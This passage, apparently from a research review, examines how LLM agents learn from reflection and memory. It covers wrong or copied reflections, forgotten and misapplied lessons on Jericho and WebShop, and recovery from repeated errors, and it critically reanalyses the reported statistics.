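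Feedback that identifies the defect makes the agent's own reflection easier. *DecompGym* (2026) asks agents to design algorithms that break large optimisation problems into smaller ones. Of 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry after reflection solved 94, while starting again from the original task solved 67. The reflecting agents could read a judge's reason for rejecting their method, such as an unproven claim that it would find the best solution. Agents that started again often repeated that claim.

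The benefit of reflection differed between models. Within three attempts, reflection raised the number of problems Claude Sonnet 5 solved from 61 to 78 out of 81, but GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with reflection and 76 without it. GPT-6 Luna usually failed because its solution fell short of the target value, and a message reporting the shortfall does not identify which part of the algorithm to change.

### Wrong lessons

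A mistaken reflection can stay in memory and keep misleading the agent. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs of Reflexion agents using GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that led to at least one reflection, half or more of the later reflections nearly copied earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to find. One agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine but wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, even though it received the correct task description at the start of every attempt.

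When Dixit and colleagues erased the memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with its reflections. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts. They conclude that those 14 tasks were beyond the agent anyway, but they also report that the original agent solved all of them, one in only two attempts. Either the reflections helped with some of those tasks despite naming the wrong object, or the reruns differed in some other way.

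Correcting the reflections did not help much more. The researchers replaced the agent's open-ended diagnosis with a program-extracted list of failed and repeated actions from the run. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, always named the right object and solved two. Naming the right object is a very low standard for a reflection, so these results don't show that a full and correct diagnosis would have helped as little.

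A lesson can also recommend the original mistake, which *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls a "self-confirmation trap". In its example, customers may not use travel certificates to pay for reservation changes. When the system rejects such a payment, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order. It stores the advice to reorder the steps and try the certificates again.

### Forgotten and misapplied lessons

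Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as they study more runs. The table shows how often agents on Jericho avoided a failure from a run they had studied, either right after studying it or after nine unrelated runs.

| Method | After 1 run | After 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no memory) | 23.3% | 8.3% |
| Looking up similar runs (RAG) | 30.8% | 9.1% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 16.7% |
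| EvoTest | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| MemRL | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoSkill | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 36.4% |

EvoTest, which keeps a memory and also rewrites the agent's instructions, lost most of its advantage. But ReAct, which stores no lessons, also had its rate fall, by 15 points, so the cases after ten runs may just have been harder. Relative to ReAct, four of the six memory methods did better after ten runs than after one.

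Each percentage also appears to rest on about a dozen cases. ReMem's 36.4% fits 4 of 11, EvoTest's 16.7% fits 2 of 12 and ReAct's 8.3% fits 1 of 12. One or two different outcomes would change the order of the methods, so these figures are too uncertain to show that agents forget or that ReMem prevents forgetting.

Lessons can also do harm when the agent applies them to a different task. After studying a failure from another Jericho game, every agent with a memory made less progress than ReAct (17.6% to 23.0%, compared with 23.9%). AutoSkill, which turns experience into reusable skills, made the least progress but avoided the given failure most often, in 46.2% of cases. The gap in progress disappeared after ten runs, and most of the differences are small.

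For example, one reflection on a detective game was that the agent should always go north from the chief's office, search the mayor's home first and stay out of the restaurant. These directions are useless in another game. A second reflection on the same game was that the agent should examine any object a character hands over and avoid places that had previously led to death. This advice could help in other games.

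Ji and colleagues tested whether the harm comes from showing lessons at the wrong time. They started with ACE, a method that keeps a growing list of advice in the agent's context. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, one agent found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives, as its lessons about failed searches advised, and never bought anything. Removing the lessons about failures raised ACE's average reward from 0.335 to 0.391 out of 1.

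The lessons still helped when the agent saw them at the right moment. Sentry hides its lessons until it diagnoses a matching problem, then shows the agent at most five. With a fixed set of lessons, the reward was 0.364, compared with 0.251 for Sentry without lessons. The reward fell to 0.296 when the agent could also see the whole set all the time. In the refund example, a lesson about superseded files would appear when the agent was about to rely on such a file, not while it was answering a question about delivery times. The agent used a model with 9 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at ignoring advice that does not apply.

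### Recovering from the same kind of error twice

Agents can also learn from an error within a single run, without a written reflection. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents ReInBench, a dataset of 1,403 errors made by agents working on computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help. The researchers paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed.

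Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier recovery gave the agent feedback and corrective actions that it could reuse. But some types of error are easier to recover from, and an agent that has already recovered from an error is more likely to have met an easy type. The pairs also overlap, so an agent that made the same error four times and corrected it each time would contribute six successful pairs. It would be fairer to take one type of error and check whether agents recover from it more often the second time than the first.

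Each of the 200 same-type pairs contains a repeated mistake, so if the agents learned anything, they learned to correct the error rather than avoid it. Recovering from only some errors was also of little use: agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.
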